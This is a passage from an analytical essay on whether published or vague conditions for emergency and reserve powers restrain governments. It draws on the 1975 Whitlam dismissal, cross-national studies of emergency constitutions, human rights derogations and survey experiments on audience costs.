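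Luo (2022), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, gives an example of what a code might leave out. The Australian Republic Movement has proposed a written rule that would prevent a head of state from dismissing a prime minister who has the confidence of the House of Representatives. In 1932 Jack Lang, the premier of New South Wales, had a majority but was ordering officials to defy federal law. The state's governor, Sir Philip Game, told him to obey the law or resign, and dismissed him when he refused. Under a rule like this, Lang would have known that the governor could not dismiss him. Courts might have dealt with him instead, but Luo notes that they can be slow and that some illegal spending never comes before them.

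Supporters of codification worry about the governor-general as well as the politicians. Herbert Evatt, an Australian judge and later a party leader, argued in 1936 that vague powers could lead a cautious governor-general not to act and allow a reckless one to act without good grounds. Kirkpatrick (2019), in *To Dismiss, or Not to Dismiss?*, calls the current position in New Zealand effectively a blank cheque, since nobody can show that a governor-general has chosen the wrong ground for a dismissal. He would give the power of dismissal to Parliament.

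Twomey prefers reforms that remove the disputes most likely to require a governor's intervention. Several Australian states have fixed election dates, and in New South Wales and Victoria the upper house can no longer block the government's ordinary spending. These reforms don't require agreement on a list of grounds for dismissal.

As with other rarely used powers, it is hard to tell whether vagueness has deterred anyone, but it deterred neither side in the most famous Australian case.

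### The dismissal of Gough Whitlam

Gough Whitlam's Labor government had a majority in the House of Representatives in 1975, but the opposition controlled the Senate. In October the Senate deferred the bills that funded the government. Malcolm Fraser, the opposition leader, wanted to force an early election, and Whitlam refused to call one.

Each side had a legal opinion in its favour. Bob Ellicott, a senior opposition lawyer, wrote that the Governor-General, Sir John Kerr, could dismiss a prime minister who could not obtain funds and would not call an election. Maurice Byers, the government's Solicitor-General, disagreed. This legal uncertainty gave both leaders a reason to hold out, though it is supposed to make politicians careful.

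Kerr decided to act if the deadlock had not ended by 11 November, because 13 December was the last practical date for an election that year. On 11 November Whitlam was about to advise an election for half the Senate, but Kerr dismissed him first and appointed Fraser as prime minister. The Senate passed the funding bills that afternoon, and Kerr dissolved both houses. Kirkpatrick points out that the government still had enough money for 19 days.

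Kerr gave Whitlam no warning. A prime minister could ask the Queen to remove the governor-general, and at an official dinner in October Whitlam had joked about which of them would get to her first. Kerr told the palace that everyone laughed, in a letter quoted in The Canberra Times' *Letters describe country on collision course of historic proportions*. But he took the joke seriously. On 20 November he wrote that if he had given Whitlam 24 hours to think, each might have been trying to dismiss the other, which he called "an impossible position for the Queen", ABC News' *'Palace letters' between Sir John Kerr, Queen released* reports.

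Schelling had described the same problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A householder and a burglar, both armed, meet in the dark. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Kerr's fear was reasonable but does not fully justify his silence. He could dismiss Whitlam on the spot, while Whitlam had to go through the Queen. According to The Conversation's *Palace letters show the Queen did not advise or encourage Kerr*, Kerr knew this but had also been told that the Queen would eventually have to follow her prime minister's advice. Similarly, in Tuvalu in 2013, the prime minister advised the Queen to dismiss the governor-general, who then dismissed him. The palace took its time, and Twomey, in *Parliament, the Executive and Vice-Regal Reserve Powers*, concludes that the governor-general always wins such a race. Kerr could probably have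 warned Whitlam and still acted first, though this would have involved the Queen.

A written rule might have prevented the crisis, depending on its content. If the rule had protected any prime minister with a majority in the House, Fraser would have had much less reason to wait for Kerr to intervene. If it had required the dismissal of a prime minister who could not obtain funds, Whitlam might have called an election, but such crises would have become more common because every later opposition with a Senate majority would have known how to force an election. Under either rule, the incentive to act first would have remained unless the rule also stopped the prime minister from seeking the governor-general's removal during the dispute.

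### A published code of practice

Some observers blame a 2008 dispute in Canada on the lack of clear rules. Stephen Harper's minority government was about to lose a confidence vote, only weeks after an election. Harper asked the Governor-General, Michaëlle Jean, to suspend Parliament, and she agreed. Bruce Hicks, a political scientist who commented on the dispute in the media at the time, thought that public speculation about her decision had made the dispute feel like a crisis. A later analysis sorted 25 constitutional scholars into four schools of thought, although most agreed that she could have refused.

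Hicks proposed that governors-general publicly adopt a general rule of using the reserve powers in the way that leaves elected members of parliament the most options. Davidson (2025), in *Uncertainty and the Exercise of Reserve Powers*, wants Australia to put this rule in a published code of practice. Parliament would approve the code, perhaps by a two-thirds majority, and courts could not enforce it. Under the code, the governor-general could also be asked to give written reasons for each decision. Davidson argues that the code would make decisions more predictable while leaving the conventions flexible enough for new situations.

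In 1975, the rule would have favoured waiting. Kerr had 19 days before the money ran out, and public pressure might have made one side give way. Davidson concedes that a dispute over funding leaves less time than most. The code would not have removed Kerr's fear of being dismissed first, and a public promise to be patient would have given Whitlam more time to ask the Queen to dismiss him.

The rule is less helpful for the Canadian dispute, because two governors-general could follow it sincerely and reach different decisions. Refusing Harper's request would have let members vote on his government at once. Granting it only delayed the vote, but by the time Parliament returned in January the opposition's plan for a coalition was collapsing. The evidence that uncertainty did lasting harm is also thin, since it consists mainly of Hicks's own observations and the disagreement among scholars. The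 case for requiring written reasons is stronger, because they would give the next prime minister and governor-general a precedent to consult.

### When vagueness deters

Whether a vague threat works better than a published threshold depends partly on how much the target has to lose. Suppose a target can choose any level of misconduct from 0 to 10 and gains 1 for each level. If the holder of the emergency power uses it, the target keeps those gains but suffers a separate loss. The table compares a threshold known to be at 6 with one that the target thinks is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10.

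| Loss if the holder acts | Line known to be at 6 | Line unknown, from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Target stops at 6 | Target goes to 10 and the holder acts |
| 12 | Target stops at 6 | Target stops at 2 |

When the target doesn't know where the line is, each level above 2 adds one-eighth to the chance that the holder will act. If the target would lose 12 when the holder acts, each extra level adds an average loss of 1.5 for a gain of 1, so the target stays at 2. If it would lose 6, the average loss is 0.75, and the target keeps going.

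Doubts about the holder's resolve weaken a vague threat more than a published one. If the loss is 12 but the target thinks the holder has a 50 per cent chance of never acting, the average loss is the same as in the first row. The target then ignores an unknown line but would still stop at a known one. So a vague threat works well for a holder with a severe power and a reputation for using it, but a holder whose resolve is in doubt usually does better to publish a line.

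A threshold is also hard to keep secret if the holder of the power always gives notice before acting, because a target can push forward until the warning comes and then stop. A holder who might act without notice leaves the target uncertain, but also gives it a reason to strike first if it can. Vagueness is therefore safer when the target cannot remove or disable the holder. It also works better when nobody else needs reassurance, so it suits a dispute with one reckless bank better than a general panic among depositors.

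A holder of emergency powers may also be vague because it has not decided what to do. Outsiders cannot tell this from deliberate vagueness until there is a crisis, and undecided officials have an obvious reason to call their silence a strategy. A legislature or auditor could check in confidence whether the holder has settled who would decide, under what legal authority and on what evidence. If it has not, officials may still be arguing during the first emergency about whether they are allowed to act.

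## The view that politics decides, and the record of emergency constitutions

Whether the holder of an emergency power publishes its conditions for using it or keeps them vague may matter less than who would support its use. The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that no rule could govern an emergency. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that politics is the main restraint on leaders in a crisis and that law is a weak one. If either view is right, rewriting the published conditions for a power should change its use very little.

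### Schmitt on the exception

Schmitt began *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning a danger so extreme that existing law does not provide for it. He reasoned that legislators write rules for circumstances they know, and that in an extreme danger those circumstances no longer hold. Nobody can therefore list in advance the facts that amount to an emergency or the measures that will end it, and a constitution can at most name who decides. If he is right, a published trigger works only in crises mild enough for its drafters to have imagined.

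Schmitt applied the argument to Article 48 of the Weimar constitution. The article listed seven rights that the president could suspend, and most German lawyers read the list as a limit. Schmitt argued in 1924 that the president could also depart from other articles if the danger required it. He later defended government by decree, and he joined the Nazi party in 1933.

His politics do not make his argument wrong, but his conclusion goes further than his premise. Nobody can foresee every emergency, but a time limit or a legislative vote works without that foresight. South Korea's legislators ended martial law in 2024 without first having to agree on what counts as an emergency.

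Ireland's constitution allows a state of emergency only in war or armed rebellion, so it did not cover the pandemic of 2020. Schmitt would not have expected the drafters to foresee such a danger. But the government did not have to act outside the law, because parliament amended a 1947 health act and ministers made regulations under it. Schmitt's argument is therefore stronger against defining emergencies in advance than against prescribing a procedure for responding to them.

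### Posner and Vermeule's unbound executive

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Posner and Vermeule argue that law restrains American presidents only weakly. Congress and the courts know less than the executive and move more slowly, so in a crisis they mostly approve what it asks for. Congress authorised force within a week of the September 2001 attacks. In 2008, within a fortnight of the Treasury's request, it approved $700 billion to stabilise the banks, although the House voted down an earlier version. Judges can act only once somebody sues, and vague standards such as "reasonable" let them approve almost anything. Statutes meant to control the president, including the National Emergencies Act, leave the important words undefined.

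Politics is a much stronger restraint, in their view. A president wants to be re-elected or to leave the office to an ally, and needs popularity to get anything through Congress. Voters who suspect a power grab can withdraw their support without proving that anyone broke a law.

Distrust also hurts a president who means well, because voters cannot see motives and may refuse powers that the country needs. Posner and Vermeule think such a president will voluntarily accept limits to win trust, for example by appointing members of the other party, inviting outside review or explaining decisions in public.

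An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose public trust is worth 5 to any leader. A leader who wants the power only for real emergencies gives up 2 by publishing a limit, and one who plans to exploit it gives up 7. The honest leader gains 3 overall by publishing and the exploiter would lose 2, so only the honest leader publishes, and voters are right to trust the limit. But if voters stop paying attention to breaches, the exploiter might give up only 4 by publishing. Both leaders would then publish, and voters could not tell from the declaration which kind of leader they had.

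Under this theory, leaders who publish limits may behave better than leaders who don't, even if the limits change nobody's conduct. This makes it hard to tell from the evidence whether the limits have any effect.

The best reply to Posner and Vermeule starts from their own account. A limit can win trust only if an executive would suffer for breaking it, and in Weingast's game a published limit helps people act together to punish a breach. The text is therefore useful even if voters rather than judges enforce it. Political pressure also works through institutions that the law sets up. Elections restrain a president who cannot postpone them, and public anger reached President Yoon partly through an Assembly whose vote had legal force.

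Some evidence for this reply comes from the pandemic. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2021) used what governments did in 2020 to test the claim that ordinary checks disappear in a crisis. They argued that legislatures, courts and regional governments had played an important part in constraining national executives. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt were less impressed, pointing out in *This time is different?* (2021) that dozens of lawsuits against governments also show how often governments tried to exceed their powers. Both readings can be correct, since a court can only strike down a measure that a government has already tried.

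Posner and Vermeule were also writing about the United States, where presidents face competitive elections. Where leaders can rig elections or jail their opponents, political restraint may be as weak as legal restraint.

### How strict a constitution is

Researchers can test the sceptics' claim by comparing countries. If politics decides, governments with strict constitutions should declare emergencies about as often as governments with lax ones when they face similar dangers.

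To measure strictness, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2016), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, built an index from six features of each constitution's emergency provisions. It has two parts, each running from 0 to 1:

- The cost index covers who may declare an emergency, who must approve it and how many kinds of event count as grounds. A high score means that declaring is cheap.
- The benefit index covers what the government gains, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, seize property or censor the media. A high score means large gains.

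*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) compared these scores with the emergencies that governments declared between 1985 and 2014. At least 137 countries had one or more. Where an emergency was easier to declare, governments declared more of them after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. Turmoil was more likely to lead to an emergency when the country was also in an economic crisis.

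The difference makes sense if a government declares an emergency whenever its gain exceeds the difficulty of getting approval. Suppose that after a disaster the gain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, while in political turmoil, when the government may fall, it lies between 6 and 16. If stricter approval rules raise the difficulty from 2 to 5, the share of disasters that lead to a declaration falls from 80 to 50 per cent, but every government in turmoil still declares. So the constitution's text can matter in ordinary crises even though politics can decide the outcome when a government's hold on power is threatened, which is when people who fear abuse worry most.

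Two other explanations are possible. The cost index includes the number of permitted grounds, and many constitutions mention war or rebellion but not natural disasters, so some governments may have declared no emergency after a flood because floods were not a permitted ground. A government in turmoil may also ignore the approval procedure, in which case its strictness would make no difference.

Bjørnskov and Voigt report signs that constitutions constrained even governments that had taken power in military coups, which is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' view. Officers who have just overthrown a government seem unlikely to fear voters or courts, though they may want to look lawful to other officers or foreign lenders.

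In a study of natural disasters that accounted for the type of disaster and the number of people affected, the two economists found more deaths where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers. This suggests that fewer declarations after disasters do not lead to more deaths by leaving governments unable to act. The link is tentative, because the number of people affected is a rough measure of how dangerous a disaster was. The economists also found more harm to basic rights where an emergency was easier to call. In *Emergencies* (2022), they consider it most plausible that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

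### Countries without written provisions

About one constitution in ten has no emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries with such constitutions declared significantly more emergencies than other countries, the opposite of what we would expect if writing a power down invited its use.

This counts against the loaded-weapon argument in its simplest form, but countries without constitutional provisions usually declare emergencies under ordinary statutes, so the comparison is between two kinds of written law. In *State of Emergency* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt say they study constitutions because a legislature can change a statute quickly, even when an emergency is already in sight. A constitution is harder to change in a panic, so the finding fits the view that limits restrain people who hold emergency powers when they cannot easily alter those limits.

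The evidence for it is thin, however. It comes from descriptive statistics, which do not control for other differences between the two groups. The group without provisions is also small, so one country that declares emergencies as often as the United States could raise the group's average considerably.

A country can also have unwritten emergency powers. *Covid-19 and Emergency laws in Denmark* describes a principle of "constitutional necessity", which Danish scholars and courts recognise as an unwritten part of the constitution. It lets the authorities take otherwise unconstitutional measures against a very serious threat to the state. Because they can do this without formally proclaiming an emergency, a count of declarations would not include these measures.

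### Unlawful emergencies

Declaring emergencies frequently is different from breaking the rules that govern them. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations and judged 115, or 13 per cent, unlawful. According to the 2021 working-paper version, an emergency could count as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, broke the constitution's rules during it or kept it going too long.

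Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution. Political turmoil also led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. This supports the idea that some governments ignored the approval rules, which would partly explain why the rules had no visible effect on declarations during turmoil.

Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This is the most surprising result, because Ackerman's scheme relies on legislators to control an emergency, which would suggest that an additional vote helps keep governments within the law.

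This does not show that the requirement makes governments behave worse. If governments skip any required vote 10 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of emergencies are unlawful when one vote is required and 19 per cent when two are, because there are more ways to break the rules. The requirement could also prevent many lawful declarations. If it cut total declarations from 50 to 25 and unlawful ones from 5 to 4, the unlawful share would rise from 10 to 16 per cent even though both lawful and unlawful declarations fell.

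Some governments may instead have acted unlawfully because the lawful route was too slow or because they expected to lose the vote. To find out, researchers would have to check which rule each government broke. If most failed to get the second chamber's approval, that requirement was probably what led them to act unlawfully.

The working paper also reports results for 97 emergencies that governments declared in response to domestic events. Unlawful emergencies were more common in countries with two legislative chambers, in countries in recession, and where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. The last result counts against the view that strict rules cause unlawful conduct, because a longer list should make it easier to stay within the law. Permissive constitutions may encourage governments to exceed their legal powers, or turbulent countries may write longer lists,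 but a sample of 97 is too small to settle the question.

Researchers also had to judge what counted as "unlawful". Canadian judges spent years on one emergency and did not all agree, so a team classifying 853 emergencies will have had to make some debatable decisions.

### The pandemic

During the pandemic, nearly every government faced a similar emergency within a few weeks. Italy declared a state of emergency on 31 January 2020, and by 10 May, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had done the same. Bjørnskov and Voigt considered this close to a natural experiment.

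They estimated how likely each of 158 countries was to declare an emergency on each day. Governments that stood to gain more power from a declaration were much more likely to make one. An increase of 0.1 in the benefit score, which measures that gain, was associated with more than double the estimated odds of declaring on a given day. The ease of declaring did not predict declarations, although it had in their study of earlier natural disasters. This may be because legislators were as frightened as ministers, so even a demanding approval rule was easy to satisfy.

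They concluded that governments had behaved as power-maximisers and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Their own estimates do not support the second claim, because declarations became significantly more likely as recorded infections rose. The first claim is plausible but not proved, because a government may declare an emergency to gain powers that are useful against a dangerous disease, and this looks the same in the data as wanting power for its own sake.

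Some governments avoided formally declaring an emergency. President Alberto Fernández of Argentina issued about 50 emergency decrees instead. India's government imposed a strict national lockdown by executive order without involving parliament. Voters in both countries remember earlier abuses of emergency powers, which may have made a formal declaration politically damaging. Bangladesh's government called its lockdown a "general holiday". This is roughly what Posner and Vermeule would predict, since public opinion influenced what governments called their measures more than it influenced the measures themselves.

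Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether governments more generally had used decrees instead of emergency declarations. They grouped countries by whether the government had above-average power to rule by decree, and by how much power it would gain from declaring an emergency. The table shows the chance that a government in each group declared one.

| | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
|---|---|---|
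| Democracies, small gain from declaring | 79% | 41% |
| Democracies, large gain from declaring | 79% | 60% |
| Autocracies, small gain from declaring | 18% | 45% |
| Autocracies, large gain from declaring | 57% | 20% |

Democratic governments that could rule by decree declared fewer emergencies, as the substitution argument predicts. The pattern is less consistent in autocracies, where strong decree powers went with more declarations when the gain was small. Dividing the countries into eight groups leaves few in each, so the figure for any one group may not mean much.

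Other governments declared an emergency but avoided the checks attached to it. Serbia's constitution requires parliament to confirm a state of emergency. The government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, then argued that parliament could not meet.

Spain's constitution provides for several kinds of emergency. The government imposed its COVID-19 lockdown under a "state of alarm", which it could declare before asking parliament. In July 2021, more than a year later, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the lockdown had suspended rights and so required a "state of exception", as the IACL-AIDC Blog's *COVID-19 and the Notion of “Emergency”* recounts. Parliament must approve a state of exception in advance. But the state of exception was designed for political crises, so the government had a reasonable argument for its choice.

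Bjørnskov and Voigt's later study, *Covid and the Constitution* (2026), found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies, the opposite of the earlier pattern. The risk was also higher where the rule of law was better and where emergency provisions were more permissive. A democracy usually has more rules that a lockdown can break, and its courts and newspapers are better at exposing a breach. An autocrat who can close the streets at will has less need to break the law. Still, the result makes it harder to claim that democratic governments reliably keep to published limits when the public wants drastic action.

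### Public notice of suspended rights

Human rights treaties provide a more direct way to study publicity. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European and American conventions let a government suspend some rights in an emergency, a step called derogation, but require it to give public notice. Under the Covenant, the notice must state which rights the government is suspending, why, and when the suspension ends. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, are non-derogable, meaning no emergency justifies suspending them.

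Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, asked which governments give notice. They found 1,193 cases between 1977 and 2007 in which a country belonged to one of the treaties and had an emergency in a given year. Governments had a derogation in force in only about 20 per cent of them. Being a stable democracy roughly doubled the odds of derogating, as did having courts that could review the executive's decisions, and countries with both were the most likely to derogate.

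Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that governments give notice mainly to reassure people at home. Suppose a government announces that it is restricting public assembly in one region for twelve months because of riots. The announcement makes the danger more believable, so voters and judges may tolerate the restriction at first. But they can check whether the government extends it to other regions or keeps it after the year is up. A government that has nothing to fear from voters or judges gains little from giving notice, and may draw attention to abuses it would rather hide.

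This is close to Posner and Vermeule's account of leaders who publish limits to win trust, except that courts are part of the audience. For example, after the attacks of September 2001, Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The Home Secretary, David Blunkett, promised not to keep the measures longer than necessary, and said that his head was "on the block" if he got it wrong. In December 2004 the country's highest court deferred to ministers' judgment that there was an emergency, but quashed the derogation because their response, detaining only foreigners, was disproportionate and discriminatory. The following year, Parliament replaced detention with restrictions on suspects' movements.

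Governments in autocracies and in countries with weak courts gave notice of derogations less often. When they did, they tended to give less information and to keep the derogations in place longer. Some stable democracies also derogated for many years, but only when they faced extreme political violence.

Neumayer (2013), in *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?*, studied how governments behaved after giving notice of derogation between 1981 and 2008. Autocracies increased their violations of both rights they could suspend and rights they could not. Governments between autocracy and democracy violated some rights of each kind more often. He found no statistically significant change in democracies.

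Public notice did not stop abuse in the countries where people most needed protection. The results cannot show whether it helped in democracies, because those governments might have behaved equally well without it. In autocracies, the same crisis may have led to both the notice and the abuse, and the abuse might have been worse without notice.

*Pandemic Pass?* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss, 2024) compares governments that gave notice during the pandemic with those that did not, following 139 countries for 15 months. More than 100 governments declared emergencies, but only 23 notified the United Nations that they were suspending rights under the Covenant. Guatemala and Peru did so most often and the Nordic countries never did, so stable democracies were not the main users of these notices this time.

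Governments that gave notice were more likely to ban gatherings and restrict movement. They also had an estimated 86 to 89 per cent chance of having no problem with time limits on their measures, compared with about 66 per cent for other governments. *Pandemic Pass?* reports in its abstract that they respected non-derogable rights, but its detailed results show no measurable difference between the two groups on this point.

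Chaudhry and colleagues warn that their findings are not causal. A government that already plans a short emergency loses little by giving notice, much like the honest leader who loses 2 by publishing a limit. The pattern is still plausible, because anyone can see that a deadline has passed, whereas police abuse is easier to hide and the officers responsible may never have heard of the Covenant.

### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

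All these studies report correlations, and countries often choose their constitutions in response to the trouble they expect. After decades of nearly permanent emergency rule, Egypt adopted a constitution in 2014 that requires two-thirds of parliament to approve the renewal of an emergency. From 2017 the president avoided this requirement by letting each emergency lapse and declaring a new one a few days later. Countries like Egypt make strict conditions look useless. A peaceful country whose parties trust one another may also adopt strict conditions, and it will make them look effective.

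The same problem affects studies of the effects of emergencies. Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) found in *Autocratization by Decree* that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Emergency powers may well contribute to this erosion. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used the emergency that followed the failed coup of 2016 to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees. But coups and uprisings can damage a democracy even without an emergency declaration, and a leader who already wants to entrench himself has a reason to declare an emergency.

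Declarations are also an incomplete measure of use. Suppose governments with lax constitutions and governments with strict ones each face 100 crises. The first group declares 60 emergencies and rules by decree without a declaration in 10 more crises, while the second declares 30 and rules by decree in 40 more. Both groups take emergency measures 70 times, but a researcher who counts only declarations will conclude that strict constitutions halve the use of emergency powers. Hafner-Burton and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by searching American diplomatic reports for undeclared emergencies.

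Like the Canadian reform of 1988, the studies reveal little about the effect of publicity, because nearly all the conditions they compare, strict or lax, are public. The treaty notices come closer to a test, since some governments give them and others don't. But every government in the data that gave notice had already declared its emergency openly at home, so the notice added detail about a power that people already knew about.

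Researchers can rarely compare publicly declared powers with secret ones. Since the 1950s, American officials have drafted orders, known as presidential emergency action documents, for a president to sign in an extreme emergency, and successive administrations have kept them classified. Researchers cannot tell whether secrecy has made presidents more or less willing to use these orders, because they do not know what most of the orders would authorise or how often a president has considered signing one.

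## Whether the public punishes leaders over a stated condition

Historical records rarely show what a government would have done if its leader had said nothing in public. Survey experiments come closer because researchers can randomly assign what each respondent reads about a leader's words and actions. Most of these experiments concern threats of war, but they are relevant to every declared power because limits and promises both depend on an audience that punishes a breach.

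### Fearon's model

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon modelled an international crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment, two leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate, and neither knows how willing the other is to fight. A leader who backs down gives up whatever is in dispute and incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

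Suppose that fighting would leave a leader 5 units worse off than conceding at the start, and that the audience cost of backing down rises by 1 each week. After three weeks the audience cost is 3, so he would still rather back down than fight. After six weeks it is 6, so he would rather fight. A leader who has spoken publicly prefers to act once the audience cost exceeds the net loss from acting, which is the earlier condition for keeping a promise, *b* > −*k*.

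If the opponent would also lose 5 points from war but his audience cost rises by only half a point a week, backing down remains better for him than war for ten weeks. Once he sees that the first leader is committed, he knows that holding out means war and has a reason to concede. In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, which is why he expected democracies to signal their intentions more credibly than autocracies. The danger is that both leaders become committed before either learns how far the other will go.

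The same penalty can also hold a leader back, if he has publicly ruled out fighting.

### Measuring the penalty in both directions

Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) provided the first direct evidence that audiences penalise leaders for empty threats. Americans in his survey experiments read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in another he threatened to send troops and then did nothing. The United States stayed out in both, so the difference in approval, 16 percentage points, measures the penalty for the empty threat. The penalty grew if the president had escalated further before backing down.

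In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) added the reverse case, in which a president says the country will stay out and then sends troops. Their 2,226 participants, Americans recruited online, were younger and better educated than the general population. The table shows the share who approved of the president's conduct.

| What the president said at first | Stays out | Sends troops | Reverses course, citing new information |
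|---|---|---|---|
| The country will stay out | 51% | 41% | 51% |
| The country will send troops if the attack continues | 29% | 53% | 65% |

The president lost 22 points for staying out after threatening to act, and 12 points for sending troops after saying he would not. These rough estimates suggest that a public promise to act creates more pressure to follow through than a public limit creates to hold back.

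The president's better choice also depended on his first statement. He was 10 points better off staying out if he had said the country would, and 24 points better off sending troops if he had threatened to act. But respondents learned nothing about casualties or whether the intervention succeeded, so the 24 points leave out the support he would lose if the war went badly. Fearon's condition requires a comparison with that loss. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) therefore measured approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

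The evidence for the 12-point penalty is weaker than for the 22-point one. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint, repeated the experiment in 2021. Respondents again punished the president for making an empty threat, but not for promising to stay out and then fighting.

That is discouraging for anyone who hopes voters will enforce limits, but a promise to stay out of a war differs from the limits in an emergency law. The promise in these experiments had no stated trigger, and Levy and colleagues suspect that many people took it to mean "for now". A rule that a president may act only after a legislative vote leaves less room for that reading, so people might punish a breach more heavily, though these experiments did not test such a rule.

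### What people object to

Unlike a president who stays out of a conflict, one who makes an empty threat has both threatened force and broken his word. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated the effects of these two acts by adding a president who makes the threat and carries it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent approve of staying out, 50 per cent of threatening and following through, and 40 per cent of threatening and backing down. The 10-point drop between staying out and following through is what Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost, a penalty for having threatened force at all. The further 10-point drop for backing down is a penalty for inconsistency.

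They concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about consistency, and that the balance depends on who a leader's supporters are. If those supporters dislike an emergency power, the leader may lose support by announcing it, and then lose less than Fearon's model implies by quietly dropping the threat.

*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) identifies another problem. People who read that a president made a threat and did nothing may conclude that he failed to get what the country wanted and judge him incompetent, as they would have even if he had made no threat. These "incompetence costs" made up most of the penalty measured in the study.

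People's views of the policy also matter. In *Public Support for Economic and Military Coercion and Audience Costs*, 657 American adults read that Kazakhstan had invaded Uzbekistan and that the president had threatened either sanctions or military action. On a scale from 0 to 10, backing down from sanctions lowered average approval from 7.2 to 3.8, while backing down from military action lowered it only from 6.0 to 4.8. When the invasion posed no threat to American security, respondents did not punish a president for abandoning a military threat, because few of them had wanted military action enough to object.

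### Leaders who cite new information

The last column of the table from *Backing Out or Backing In?* may matter most for emergency powers. When the president said that new information had changed his mind and that military experts agreed, the penalty for sending troops after promising to stay out almost disappeared. A president who dropped a threat and gave this explanation was more popular than one who had stayed out from the beginning.

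Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz reported a similar result in 2012. In their experiment, 33 per cent approved of a president who never got involved, and 39 per cent approved of one who threatened force and then backed down because of new information. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign of a penalty for backing down. Party loyalty did not seem to matter much. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for an empty threat, and that even Democrats accepted his explanation that backing down was in America's interest.

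Leaders can nearly always make an excuse of this kind in an emergency. Ministers who go beyond their published powers can say that intelligence reports left them no choice, and voters usually cannot read the reports to see whether that is true. Laws that require governments to publish their reasons and hold an inquiry, such as Canada's Emergencies Act, let outsiders check the claim, although usually long after the event. Respondents in these experiments did not hear from anyone who disputed the new information. In a real emergency, an opposition party or a dissenting official could dispute it and make the excuse less effective.

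### Why history offers few examples

If audience costs are large, leaders should try hard to avoid incurring them. Suppose a successful threat is worth 3 and has a 60 per cent chance of working, and a leader whose threat fails must back down. A leader who would lose 2 by backing down expects to gain 1.0 from making the threat (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2). One who would lose 10 expects to lose 2.2 and so makes no threat. A historian who studied only failed threats would find penalties of 2 and conclude that audiences are forgiving.

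The same selection problem affects emergency powers. Governments that expect severe punishment for exceeding a limit tend to respect it, so recorded breaches come disproportionately from governments that expected little punishment.

Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to get around this problem by estimating audience costs from a model of how countries behave in repeated disputes. They found that larger audience costs encourage a country to start disputes but discourage its opponents from doing so, and that the overall effect is more peace. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the model, since nobody observes most of the costs directly.

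Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, think that researchers have overstated the selection problem. Some leaders do fail to carry out public threats, and historians can study what happens to them. Snyder and Borghard examined crises since 1945 and found no clear case in which the public had opposed using force, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished him for backing down.

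The Suez crisis of 1956 should have been a case of the public punishing leaders over a stated condition. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it, and threatened to use whatever force was necessary. They bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force. They accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to credit.

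British voters opposed military action in the Suez crisis by 44 per cent to 37 when it began. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the crisis. He resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, though some hawkish members of his party may have encouraged him to go. The Conservatives won a larger majority at the next election. Eden's critics attacked him for using force at all and for lying to Parliament about his collusion with Israel, but hardly any complained that he had failed to keep his word.

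One could object that this was not a pure bluff because Britain partly carried out its threat. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had fulfilled the ultimatum.

President Jimmy Carter suffered politically during the Iran hostage crisis, but the timing does not fit Fearon's model. By January 1980, 58 per cent of Americans thought he should have taken stronger action to free the diplomats held in Tehran. He made his clearest military threats in April, partly because of that pressure. The public already wanted force, so it would probably have punished him for weakness even if he had made no threats.

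Snyder and Borghard also found that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to commit themselves. They usually leave the timing, the response or the trigger vague, which lets them back down later. Large audience costs are therefore rare, even if voters would impose them on a leader who clearly failed to carry out a threat.

### The commitment trap

American officials had been deliberately vague about whether they would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. In *The Commitment Trap* (2000), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that if this implied threat failed to deter an attack, the president would feel pressure to use nuclear weapons to protect America's credibility, even if conventional weapons would serve better. Supporters of the policy thought that it frightened enemies without obliging the president to do anything.

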